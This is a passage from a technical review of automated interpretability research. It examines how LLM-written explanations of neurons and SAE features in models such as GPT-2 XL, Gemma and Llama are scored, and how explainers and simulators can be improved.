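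Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the exemplar and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of cases, and VocabProj gave a more general version of the same concept in 23%. They described different aspects that made sense together in another 23%, and had no clear connection in 13%. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog post on the same work, gives an example of a feature with two aspects that make sense together. It is active on "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral" and promotes "week", "day" and "year", so it seems to help produce phrases like "election year".

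Some units seem impossible to explain only because the text collection contains nothing that activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma features with no known activations and built prompts from the tokens and descriptions produced by VocabProj and TokenChange. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in MLP layers.

### Must neurons in larger models be more complex?

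Readers of OpenAI's results disagreed in 2023 about whether a single neuron must become harder to explain as its model grows. One view was that a more capable mind uses more sophisticated procedures, so understanding any part of it takes more intelligence. The reply was that a larger model has more neurons to explain, but each may be no more complicated, or even simpler, if the model divides the work among more of them.

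The reply included a toy example in which every neuron performs an elementary operation on two neurons in the layer below. A neuron in layer 6 then depends on up to 64 inputs, and one in layer 32 on up to about 4 billion, so the layer 32 neuron is vastly more complex when explained from the text. But someone who already understands layer 31 has to learn only one more elementary operation to understand a neuron in layer 32.

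This is a good argument for explaining a model layer by layer, and the "number" neuron in GPT-2 Large supports it, since its triggers are varied as text but simple as a list of the attention heads that switch it on. But OpenAI's explainer sees only text and activations, so it has to account for the full complexity of a late neuron. Real neurons also take input from far more than two others, and a layer-by-layer account needs reliable explanations of the neurons in the layers below, but few neurons in GPT-2 XL have them.

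### Concepts without a word

OpenAI suggests that some neurons represent concepts people have no word for. This suggestion is the hardest to test, because an explanation that fails for lack of a word looks the same as one that fails because the explainer missed something.

A pattern can look meaningless but have a simple description. The list of tokens that push Gibson's neuron 704 towards Commonwealth English starts with "pract", "foc" and "recogn", which look like meaningless fragments. The pattern becomes clear when "colour" and "favour" appear further down the list, since "practise", "focussed" and "recognise" are also British spellings, which GPT-2 probably splits into pieces. Other patterns are easy to describe but can't be seen in an excerpt. EleutherAI found GPT-2 features that respond to a token's position in the text, regardless of the token, though they made up less than 0.1% of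 the features in any layer.

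## How much of a low score comes from the scoring?

A good explanation can get a low score because the simulator uses it poorly. Choi and colleagues compared two simulators on the same neurons, explanations and excerpts. The average score was 0.61 with Llama-3.1-8B, which they had fine-tuned (trained further) for the task. It fell to 0.38 with Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost nine times as large but was only prompted.

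A low score can come from the feature, the explanation or the simulator, and the score alone doesn't show which. The feature may be active on text with no coherent pattern, the explanation may leave out a topic or tone the excerpts share, or the simulator may be poor. *DECODE* (2026), which is about diagnosing such failures in SAE features, separates the first two cases.

A simple model shows how much a simulator can hide. Suppose an ideal reader of the explanation would score $r^*$, and the simulator's predictions are a noisy copy of that reader's, with errors unrelated to the neuron's activity. The simulation score is then

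$$r = \rho\, r^*$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the simulator's predictions and the ideal reader's. If $\rho$ is 0.5, an explanation worth 0.8 scores 0.4. For the average explanation of a GPT-2 XL neuron to be worth 0.8 and still score 0.151, $\rho$ would have to be about 0.19. GPT-4 can't be that poor a simulator across the board, because $\rho$ is never lower than the score itself and the best thousand neurons score above 0.8. It could still be poor for explanations that are hard to apply, such as those that depend on context.

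### Training a simulator

The fine-tuned simulator predicts a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token without sample neurons or "unknown" placeholders in its prompt, so it takes much less compute to run. The ideal training data would be accurate explanations paired with real activations, but people would have had to write those explanations, so Choi and colleagues trained the simulator in two stages.

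In the first stage, Choi and colleagues took about 2,100 neurons, with 25 excerpts for each neuron's positive activations and 25 for its negative ones. They paired each excerpt with a random explanation from the explainer's candidates and trained Llama-3.1-8B to predict the real activations. Many of these explanations must have been poor, but the resulting simulator was good enough to rank candidates. They used it to rank the explanations for 2,000 newly drawn neurons, then trained the final simulator on these neurons and their top-ranked explanations.

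At first the simulator couldn't score explanations that named one of Llama's special markers, such as the one that opens every text, because it used the same markers itself. Even a correct explanation of a neuron that responds to such a marker would have failed. Choi and colleagues fixed this by giving the simulator separate tokens for the markers in the excerpts.

Choi and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning can teach a simulator links between wording and activations that people wouldn't recognise. Suppose that neurons described as responding to "technical terms" are often most active just after an opening bracket. A simulator trained on them could learn to predict high activations there, and the vague phrase would score well even though a person reading it would have no reason to think of brackets. They suggest training future simulators on the activations that people predict from an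 explanation.

Such links probably don't account for most of the gain, since explanations by a human expert gained almost as much from the fine-tuned simulator (0.21, compared with 0.23). But the comparison favours the fine-tuned simulator, because Choi and colleagues used its scores on other excerpts to choose which explanations to test, and they gave the 70B model OpenAI's prompt format without trying to improve the format.

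### Do larger simulators give higher scores?

Atkinson and Feucht report that simulators in OpenAI's experiments improved with size but did not reach human performance. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found the same trend with newer models. On the same explanations of SAE features, the median simulation score was 0.26 with Llama 8B, 0.29 with Llama 70B and 0.33 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These gains are much smaller than the one Choi and colleagues got from fine-tuning.

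*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about GPT-2 XL. Chen took 400 of OpenAI's neurons with GPT-4's explanations and ran new simulators on the same excerpts. GPT-4's original predictions averaged 0.160 on this sample, and Llama-3.1-8B, prompted in OpenAI's way, averaged 0.125. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed options instead of writing text, had the highest average, 0.197. Its average dropped to 0.017 when Chen shuffled the explanations among the neurons, so its predictions depend on the explanations.

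Even with Jev, the average explanation accounts for only about 4% of the variation in its neuron's activations. Chen did not test a current closed language model, which might do better. Fine-tuning might also help more. If it raised scores for GPT-2 XL in the same proportion as for Llama, the average score would rise from 0.151 to about 0.24, which corresponds to 6% of the variation. That would be a real improvement, but most explanations would still be poor.

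### The choice of test excerpts

Random-only scores are noisy for rarely active neurons, and they also tend to be low. A random sample may contain only a few weak activations, which an explanation written from the neuron's strongest excerpts may not describe. Atkinson and Feucht note that top-and-random scores are higher.

Individual scores are very noisy. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured this noise by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. For simulation scores of SAE features in Pythia-160M, the correlation was 0.86 across rewordings of the explanations but about zero across redraws of the excerpts. A single simulation score may depend more on the excerpts than on the feature. However, noise that raises some scores and lowers others can't explain a low average over 307,200 neurons.

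Top excerpts can raise the average because a simulator gets credit just for telling them apart from random ones. Chen splits the score into two parts:

$$r = \sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)}\; r_{\text{within}} + \sqrt{B\hat B}\; r_{\text{between}}$$

Here $B$ is the share of variation in the real activations that lies between excerpts rather than within them, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predicted activations. The correlation $r_{\text{within}}$ measures how well the predictions follow differences between tokens within an excerpt, and $r_{\text{between}}$ measures how well they follow differences between excerpts' average activations.

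A predictor given each excerpt's average activation, but no information about its tokens, would score $\sqrt{B}$. For the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons this averages 0.288, well above the scores of GPT-4 and Jev. Chen got 0.227 without using the explanation, from a rule that predicts activity on every token of the five top excerpts and none elsewhere. GPT-4 wasn't told which excerpts were the top ones, so it couldn't have used this rule, but a simulator that recognises an excerpt's topic gets some of the same credit. About 0.027 of Jev's 0.037 lead over GPT-4 came from the second part of the formula.

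Scores also depend on how researchers cut the excerpts. Neuronpedia stores 17-token snippets for many SAE features of GPT-2 small, and in 91% of the activating ones, the activation is strongest on the middle token, so always predicting activity there scores 0.73. Jev averaged 0.478 on such snippets, but only 0.331 on 64-token excerpts that Chen cut at random positions. The two sets also contain different proportions of inactive text, so the cutting may not account for the whole drop.

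Chen's average of 0.160 for GPT-4 is a top-and-random score, so the samples include the text that activates each neuron most strongly. The low scores for GPT-2 XL therefore can't come simply from samples that contain no activity, and a more representative sample might lower them further.

### Detection and fuzzing

Detection and fuzzing replace token-by-token prediction with yes-or-no questions. In discussing them, EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, because it also covers "bus stop". It has high recall (it covers most of the real activity) but low precision (much of the activity it predicts isn't real). The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, so it has high precision but low recall.

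For detection, EleutherAI sorted the feature's activating excerpts by strength into ten groups and took five from each, then added 20 random excerpts on which the feature was inactive. A language model acting as judge read the explanation and a random mix of five excerpts at a time, and said which ones should activate the feature. The score is the judge's balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of activating excerpts accepted} + \text{share of inactive excerpts rejected})$$

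Guessing gives 0.5.

Every excerpt in fuzzing activates the feature, but some have the wrong tokens marked. EleutherAI took seven excerpts from each strength group, marked the active tokens in five, and marked randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other two. The judge read the explanation and decided whether the marked tokens in each excerpt fitted it. The score is again balanced accuracy, but over correctly and incorrectly marked excerpts instead of activating and inactive ones.

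The table below gives approximate scores for the "stop" feature with a perfect simulator and judge. These scores hold if one "stop" in 20 follows "don't" or "won't", the two words precede "stop" equally often, and all activations are equally strong.

| Explanation | Correlation on a large random sample | Top-and-random correlation | Detection or fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
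| "Stop" (too broad) | 0.22 | close to 1 | close to 1 |
| "Stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | 0.71 | about 0.7 | 0.75 |

Only the large random sample clearly penalises the broad explanation. The other methods rarely test it on "stop" in the wrong context, because few random excerpts contain the word. EleutherAI tried using text that activates similar features as harder counterexamples, but this did not fully account for features that are active together.

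The scores that need less compute can also disagree with simulation, and with each other, when an explanation is partly right. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a feature explained as responding to web addresses with query parameters. The explanation scores 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The simulator has to work out which parts of an address activate the feature, while the judge only has to reject marks outside addresses. Another explanation, verbs that link a subject to additional information, scores 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The judge recognised the right verbs when they were marked, but the explanation was too vague about the contexts in which they activate the feature.

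Cost is the main reason to use these scores. The same paper estimates the price of scoring 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each:

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation in one pass | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

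The paper also compared the scores with human judgement. People rated how well 81 explanations fitted a total of 700 excerpts, on a four-point scale from unrelated to a description of the tokens' activation. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. All three scores clearly track human judgement to some extent. But with 81 explanations, the 95% interval around 0.60 runs from roughly 0.43 to 0.73, so the ratings don't establish that fuzzing is better.

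Other evidence counts against fuzzing. EleutherAI found that its judge was very bad at recognising incorrectly marked excerpts. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, detection was the most stable score overall, while fuzzing scores changed a lot even when the explanation was only reworded. Chen found that a rule that only checks for a mark on the middle token could score about 0.98 on fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, while the language models that judged those tests scored 0.84. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from its code. The few tests that could show whether the judges used this shortcut gave no sign that they did. Even so, a high fuzzing score on such data is weak evidence for an explanation.

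### Sanity checks for the metrics

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests whether 18 metrics detect the two faults in the "stop" example. It starts from the correct labels for a neuron, which mark where its concept is present. The Missing Labels Test deletes half of these labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds an equal number of false ones, which makes it too broad. A usable metric should give a lower score in both cases, and to pass, it had to do so for more than 90% of neurons, both real ones from vision and language models and idealised ones whose activations match a concept perfectly.

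Five metrics passed:

- Pearson correlation, on uniformly sampled inputs.
- Cosine similarity, which resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the averages.
- F1, which combines precision and recall into one number.
- Intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between predicted and real activity divided by everything in either.
- AUPRC, the area under a curve of precision against recall.

Correlation with top-and-random sampling failed the Extra Labels Test because extra labels lowered it for only 60% of real neurons, compared with more than 99% when the inputs were sampled uniformly. Balanced accuracy, which EleutherAI uses for detection and fuzzing, also failed, at 54%. These metrics barely change on rarely active neurons because the false labels are such a small share of the inactive inputs.

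Oikarinen and colleagues found the same ranking of metrics when they tested them on neurons whose correct explanation they knew, such as those in a classifier's last layer. They measured how well each metric ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Ordinary correlation scored highest, at 0.88, while top-and-random correlation scored 0.66.

These failures make scores too high. Top-and-random scoring is lenient towards broad explanations, and OpenAI's researchers had already noticed that GPT-4 often writes them. Oikarinen and colleagues think this leniency is why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found relatively low F1 scores for some of OpenAI's top-scoring explanations. A better metric would probably lower the average score for GPT-2 XL.

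A metric can pass both tests and still be insufficient, and high average scores can also mislead. Heap and colleagues found that SAE features from transformers with random weights often score about as well as features from trained transformers, even though the random ones have learned nothing.

### Can the scoring explain the low averages or the decline?

Poor simulation probably explains some, but not most, of the low average score in GPT-2 XL. The small gain from Jev supports this, as does evidence from newer models that doesn't involve a simulator. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, the neurons of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B did as badly on detection as on fuzzing, with medians of 0.59 and 0.53. SAE features from the same two models got 0.74 and 0.83. The judge could do the task when the explanations were good enough, so the neurons' low scores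 come mainly from the explanations or the neurons themselves.

It is harder to tell how much of the fall in scores with depth comes from the scoring. If the simulator were equally poor in every layer, $\rho$ would be constant, and all layers would lose the same proportion of their score. The simulator would have to get worse with depth to produce a decline. This is plausible if later neurons depend more on context, because the simulator only has to match a word for "the word 'stop'", but has to find the pattern first for "words that break a pattern".

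Simulation error is unlikely to be the whole cause, though. SASC scores, which don't depend on a simulator, fell with depth in BERT. In Llama, the average score fell over the first third of the layers even though Choi and colleagues had trained their simulator on neurons from every layer. Rescoring GPT-2 XL layer by layer with a better simulator would test this more directly, but Chen's 400 neurons are too few for that, at only about eight per layer.

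A weak simulator is unlikely to be the reason scores decline with model size. Atkinson and Feucht put GPT-4 at around 1.75 trillion parameters, an unofficial estimate that would make it more than 1,000 times as large as GPT-2 XL. The excerpts are a more plausible cause. If neurons in larger models are active more rarely, a fixed number of random excerpts will contain less of their activity, and random-only scores could fall even if the explanations are just as good. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing neurons that are active equally often in models of different sizes.

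## Do stronger explainer models write higher-scoring explanations?

Better scoring alone would probably leave most explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons poor, so the explainer is the next thing to improve. In 2023, OpenAI found that more capable explainers got higher average scores, and hoped that future models would find better explanations. But Atkinson and Feucht say the scores rose slowly. Later comparisons of explainers that were prompted without special training also show modest gains.

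### Changing the model or changing the prompt

Lee and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as explainers of GPT-2 XL neurons, using a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator for both. They also tried four alternatives to OpenAI's token-by-token prompt. "Summary" shows the plain text followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens, and "highlight" puts brackets around those tokens instead. A third prompt does both, and a fourth also includes the tokens' activation values.

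They scored random neurons from every layer, along with "interpretable" neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data. Five of the authors also rated explanations of interpretable neurons from 1 to 5, without knowing which prompt had produced each one.

| Prompt | Random neurons: GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Interpretable neurons: GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human rating: GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
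| OpenAI's original | 0.096 | 0.121 | 0.242 | 0.228 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| Summary | 0.125 | 0.124 | 0.293 | 0.225 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Highlight | 0.113 | 0.124 | 0.260 | 0.224 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| Highlight and summary | 0.124 | 0.119 | 0.283 | 0.217 | 4.20 | 4.35 |
| Both, with activation values | 0.109 | 0.122 | 0.279 | 0.222 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

On random neurons, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 raised the average score from 0.096 to 0.121. Keeping GPT-3.5 and switching to the summary prompt raised it to 0.125, so changing the prompt helped at least as much as changing the model. GPT-4 scored about the same with every prompt, with no statistically significant differences. OpenAI's original format seems to have hurt mainly GPT-3.5, whose score improved even with the prompt that includes activation values, which contains nearly the same information as OpenAI's in a more readable form.

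The results for interpretable neurons are harder to explain. With the summary prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 0.293 and GPT-4 only 0.225, although people rated GPT-4's explanations slightly higher. With the original prompt, GPT-4's rating was almost a full point higher, but its simulation score was no better. The two explainers had different samples of neurons, but chance differences between the samples are unlikely to explain the 0.068 gap with the summary prompt, which is about ten times its standard error. One possible reason for the gap is that the GPT-3.5 simulator makes better use of explanations written by a model of its own family. The human ratings are also an imperfect comparison, since the raters seem to have judged each explainer's work separately.

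Lee and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't use the simulator. They gave the explainers OpenAI's 19 "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns that each have a known correct explanation, and measured how close each answer was in meaning to the correct one. GPT-4 came closer than GPT-3.5 with all five prompts. The differences were small, but together with the human ratings they suggest that GPT-4 is the better explainer, even where its simulation scores are lower.

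Prompt format may still matter with newer models. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to explain SAE features from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. It compared three prompts: OpenAI's token-by-token format, highlighted text, and highlighted text with a request for a description in a small formal language. In that language, a politician's surname after a title becomes a "political title" field followed by a "last name" field. These structured descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary ones written from highlighted text, and scored higher than those from OpenAI's format on several measures. However, the prompts included five excerpts in OpenAI's format, ten in the structured format and 20 in the ordinary highlighted format, so the number of excerpts may explain part of the difference.

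### Larger and newer explainers

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compared three explainers on SAE features. The table gives median scores, with simulation scores for only 100 of the features:

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
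| Randomly assigned explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

Increasing the explainer's size from 8 to 70 billion parameters clearly improved scores, but switching from Llama 70B to Claude made almost no difference. The paper notes that Claude might have done better with prompts designed for it, since all the prompt tuning had used Llama.

Two models of similar capability also score about the same on average. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini explained the same features of Pythia-160M from the same excerpts. Gemini Flash had an average simulation score of 0.740 and GPT-4o-mini had 0.753, too close to tell apart with about 266 features. The choice of explainer accounted for about 5% of the variation in simulation scores, compared with about half for the random draw of excerpts. The two explainers often got different scores on the same feature, but neither was consistently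 better.

None of these comparisons includes a current frontier model or one trained to reason at length before answering. *SAGE* (2025) used GPT-5 as the explainer for both its own method and the Neuronpedia baseline, so its results can't show how much GPT-5 itself adds. Neuronpedia also has explanations by newer models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *DECODE* used some of them to see where explainers agree, not to rank the explainers.

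Price is one reason so much work relies on small explainers, since a more expensive model is hard to justify if it barely improves scores. EleutherAI estimated that, at July 2024 prices, writing explanations for a million features would cost $160 with GPT-4o-mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 20 times as much.

### How many exemplars, and which ones?

An explainer can't describe a trigger that its exemplars don't show. Suppose a neuron has $K$ equally common and equally strong triggers, and the explainer sees $n$ randomly chosen excerpts, each containing one of them. If it names every trigger it sees, it will on average name a share $1-(1-1/K)^n$ of them. The score on a large random sample, with a perfect simulator and rare triggers, is roughly the square root of that share:

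$$r \approx \sqrt{1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)^n}$$

For a neuron with ten triggers, showing the explainer five excerpts gives a score of about 0.64, ten give 0.81, 20 give 0.94 and 40 give 0.99. The gains shrink quickly, and a stronger explainer can't make up for excerpts it wasn't shown. Showing only the top excerpts can make the problem worse, since they may all contain the same strong trigger.

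Real scores level off in a similar way, though over a much narrower range. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, the median fuzzing score for Llama 70B's explanations was 0.73 with 10 examples, 0.74 with 20, 0.76 with 40 and 0.75 with 60. The small gain after 10 examples suggests that most of these SAE features don't have many separate triggers. Neurons may benefit more from extra examples, but this experiment didn't include them.

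Choosing examples from the whole range of activation strengths helped about as much as showing more examples. The median fuzzing score was 0.73 with only the top-activating examples and 0.77 with examples from every part of the range. For one feature, the top-activating examples led to an explanation about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. The wider sample also contained "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. Adding these to the explanation raised its fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95 and its detection score from 0.74 to 0.93.

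A wider sample can also hide the pattern. Another feature's top examples were clearly about food, often leftovers, and the explanation based on them scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. Given the wider sample, the explainer vaguely described words near prepositions and articles, and that explanation scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection.

The advantage of wider sampling also depends on the test. These scores cover weak activations as well as strong ones, which favors explanations of the whole range. Such explanations might lose that advantage under top-and-random scoring. Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI found highly activating excerpts worked better than random ones. This doesn't contradict the later result, because OpenAI's random excerpts could contain almost no activity, whereas every example in the wider sample activated the feature.

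### Extra information and step-by-step reasoning

EleutherAI tried giving the explainer more information, including each token's activation strength and the tokens that the feature makes more likely to come next. Neither made a significant difference to average scores, although the list of next tokens helped with individual output features such as L4_12420. In the later paper, activation strengths raised the median fuzzing and detection scores by only 0.01 each.

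Step-by-step reasoning didn't help either. The prompt asked the explainer to list a few activating tokens and describe what the excerpts had in common before writing an explanation. EleutherAI found that this made Llama 3 70B focus on irrelevant details and give vaguer answers. In the later paper, which used Llama 3.1 70B, reasoning took much more time and compute, but the median fuzzing score stayed at 0.76 and the detection score fell from 0.74 to 0.73.

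EleutherAI suspected that the model's size or compression might explain the negative result. The test also used a 2024 model following a fixed list of steps. A model trained to reason could, for example, propose several patterns, check each one against every exemplar and discard those that fail. The result is therefore weak evidence about what current models could do with the same exemplars.

### Why might scores level off?

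Explanations could still improve on simulation, even though scores stopped rising between Llama 70B and Claude. Explanations written by a person scored 0.36 on simulation, compared with Claude's 0.30, and *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that specially trained explainers could beat existing SAE explanations on simulation scores. The person's explanations scored no higher on fuzzing or detection, so Llama 70B and Claude may already write explanations about as good as anyone could by those two measures.

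The exemplars may instead show no pattern for a better explainer to find. In *DECODE*, three experts examined features from a Gemma 2 9B SAE, each with 20 exemplars and explanations by Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The experts assigned 81 labels for why explanations failed. In 61 cases they blamed exemplars with no coherent pattern, and in the other 20 they thought the explainers had missed something. If the experts were right, a stronger explainer would have little to add in most of the 61 cases.

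However, people can miss patterns too. One expert first rejected the explanation "missing" for a feature because few of its excerpts seemed to fit, then noticed that other excerpts expressed the idea in different words, such as "citation omitted". *DECODE* also acknowledges that output features and polysemantic features may need a separate category from features with no pattern. And because the experts couldn't test new text, they couldn't distinguish a feature without a pattern from one whose pattern happened not to appear in its 20 excerpts.

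A better explanation may also not score much higher, because a poor simulator shrinks any improvement. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replacing Llama 70B with Claude raised the median score by 0.04 when Claude was the simulator, but by only 0.01 when it was the explainer.

The choice of test text can hide an improvement. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that responds to the idiom of having something "under one's belt" but was given the explanation "belt". A stronger explainer might name the idiom, but top-and-random scoring penalises broad explanations only lightly, so the score would hardly rise. Random variation in which excerpts are drawn can also hide a small improvement. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, five nearly identical explanations of one feature had simulation scores ranging from −0.18 to 0.73.

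Puri and colleagues found a similar problem with neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took the explanations that Choi and colleagues had selected for high simulation scores and measured their purity, meaning how far a neuron's strong activations are limited to text that fits the explanation. The 10% of explanations with the highest simulation scores had lower purity than average. New explanations from a prompted explainer had much higher purity, though text written to fit them activated the neurons slightly less reliably. An explainer can improve in ways that simulation scores don't capture.

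For GPT-2 XL neurons, missing information in the exemplars and insensitive scoring both seem to be more likely causes than an explainer that has reached its limit. A current frontier model given the same five top excerpts as GPT-4 would probably raise the average score somewhat, but it could raise it much more with a wider sample of excerpts. Researchers could test this by giving old and new explainers both sets of excerpts for a few hundred neurons, then scoring the explanations on a large random sample.

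## What do sampling many explanations and training the explainer add?

An explainer can write a different explanation each time it runs, so one way to improve its output is to run it many times and keep the best explanation. Choi and colleagues based their method for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this idea, called best-of-k sampling, and then trained new explainers on the selected explanations.

### Choosing the best of many explanations

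They first split their text into three equal parts. The explainer's exemplars come from the first, a simulator scores the candidate explanations on excerpts from the second, and the third is reserved for a final check. Sampling helps only if the candidates differ, so each prompt contains a new random selection of 10 to 20 exemplars and one sample neuron from OpenAI's 19 puzzles.

L31/N8883, the last-layer neuron whose five explanations scored from 0.01 to 0.86, shows why sampling several explanations can work so well. Its exemplars include a company notice in capital letters, a software bug report, and sentences in Russian and Italian. The explanations about technical language or stability scored lowest, and one that mentioned the capital letters "A" and "B" scored somewhat higher. The highest-scoring one listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", and the four texts contain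 "ABLE", "NOTABUG", "stabilito" and the Russian "наборов". GPT-4o-mini found the pattern in only one of the five attempts.

Including more sample neurons in the prompt lowered scores, and so did asking for step-by-step reasoning. Choi and colleagues suspect that both changes make the candidate explanations more alike. Similarity can't be the only reason extra sample neurons hurt, because they also lowered the score when GPT-4o-mini wrote only one explanation.

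Averaged over 2,000 neurons, the best score rises with the number of samples $k$ along a power law with a ceiling, which can be written as

$$\text{score}(k) \approx c - a\,k^{-b}$$

where $c$ is the ceiling and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. A curve fitted to the results for up to 25 samples correctly predicted those for 26 to 50. If $b$ were 0.5, for example, researchers would need four times as many samples to halve the remaining distance to the ceiling. The ceiling belongs to a particular explainer and prompt, and a better explainer can have a higher one.

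### Training on the winners

Choi and colleagues trained a better explainer by distillation. They had GPT-4o-mini write 50 explanations for the positive half and 50 for the negative half of each of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned it to produce the highest-scoring explanation from the exemplars. With 50 samples, the trained explainer scores as high as the untrained one would with about 150.

That is a large reduction in samples but probably a small gain in score, because the curve is nearly flat by then. With invented values of 0.6 for $c$, 0.3 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$, increasing the samples from 50 to 150 raises the average score only from 0.56 to 0.58.

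They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the best explanations that the trained GPT-4o-mini had written for 8,000 neurons. Llama scored slightly higher than its teacher, though this second round of training helped much less than the first. A student can outscore its teacher because it learns from the best of the teacher's 25 attempts rather than a typical one.

The published explanations come from the trained GPT-4o-mini, which was faster for the team to run. Explaining the positive and negative activations of all 458,752 neurons separately took about 23 million candidate explanations. Writing them cost $15,951 and simulating them cost $5,174, which together is about $0.046 per neuron. GPT-2 XL has fewer neurons, and they have no large negative activations to explain separately, so the same procedure would cost about $7,000 at the same price per candidate.

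### How much of the gain is luck?

The winning explanation may owe part of its score to the excerpts used to select it. Suppose the true scores of a neuron's candidates have standard deviation $\tau$, and the choice of excerpts adds an independent error to each with standard deviation $\epsilon$. If both follow a normal distribution, the winner's expected lead over the average candidate is

$$\text{lead on the selection text} = m_k\sqrt{\tau^2+\epsilon^2}, \qquad \text{lead on new text} = m_k\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\epsilon^2}}$$

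where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws, about 1.97 for 25 candidates. The difference between the two leads is the part due to luck.

Choi and colleagues measured this difference on 100 random neurons. On average, the best of 25 explanations scored 0.04 lower on the third part of the text than on the part used for selection. If the candidates' scores typically have a standard deviation of 0.1 on the selection text (an invented figure), the winner beats the average candidate by about 0.20 there and 0.16 on new text, so most of its lead is real. With 50 candidates, the drop would be only about 0.046.

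The drop is surprisingly small given that SAE feature scores in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* barely persisted from one draw of excerpts to the next. One likely reason is that 20 of the 25 excerpts in each of Choi and colleagues' test sets are the ones that activate the neuron most strongly in a very large collection, which makes the sets more alike.

Testing on new text can't reveal every kind of overfitting, however. The final check uses the same simulator and the same mix of excerpts, so an explanation that benefits from a weakness in either will pass it too. Chen showed that a rule could beat GPT-4's simulation scores just by separating top excerpts from random ones. Selection may therefore favour explanations that identify the right excerpts over those that identify the right tokens, and training on the selected explanations would give the explainer the same bias. Puri and colleagues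 found that the highest-scoring of these explanations had lower purity than average, which suggests that something like this may be happening.

### Rewarding explanations that activate the feature

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained explainers without a simulator. It tested each explanation by having a language model write texts that fit it and measuring how strongly those texts activated the SAE feature. Instead of exemplars, the explainer received the feature's direction from the SAE's dictionary, inserted into the explainer's activations at a placeholder in the prompt.

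The explainer first learns to imitate the explanations on Neuronpedia, most of which GPT-4o-mini wrote. It then writes several candidate explanations for each of a new set of features, and each candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. He et al. pair the best candidate, $y_w$, with one that scored clearly lower, $y_l$. They usually choose the highest-scoring of these lower candidates, so that the explainer has to learn fine distinctions.

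The explainer learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$L = -\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the explainer gives an explanation, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this round of training, and $\beta$ controls how far the explainer may move from its starting point. The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser. A second round repeats the process with candidates from the improved explainer.

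The table gives the percentage of texts written from each explanation that activated the feature, for two layers of each subject model. The explainers were the instruction-tuned versions of the subject models. Activation Oracles are models that other researchers trained to answer questions about activations.

| Source of explanations | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracles | 20.3, 27.0 | 31.2, 21.8 | 29.7, 10.2 |
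| Neuronpedia, default | 21.0, 27.8 | 33.9, 27.9 | 37.6, 16.2 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 38.9, 49.3 | 54.5, 46.7 | 35.3, 18.6 |
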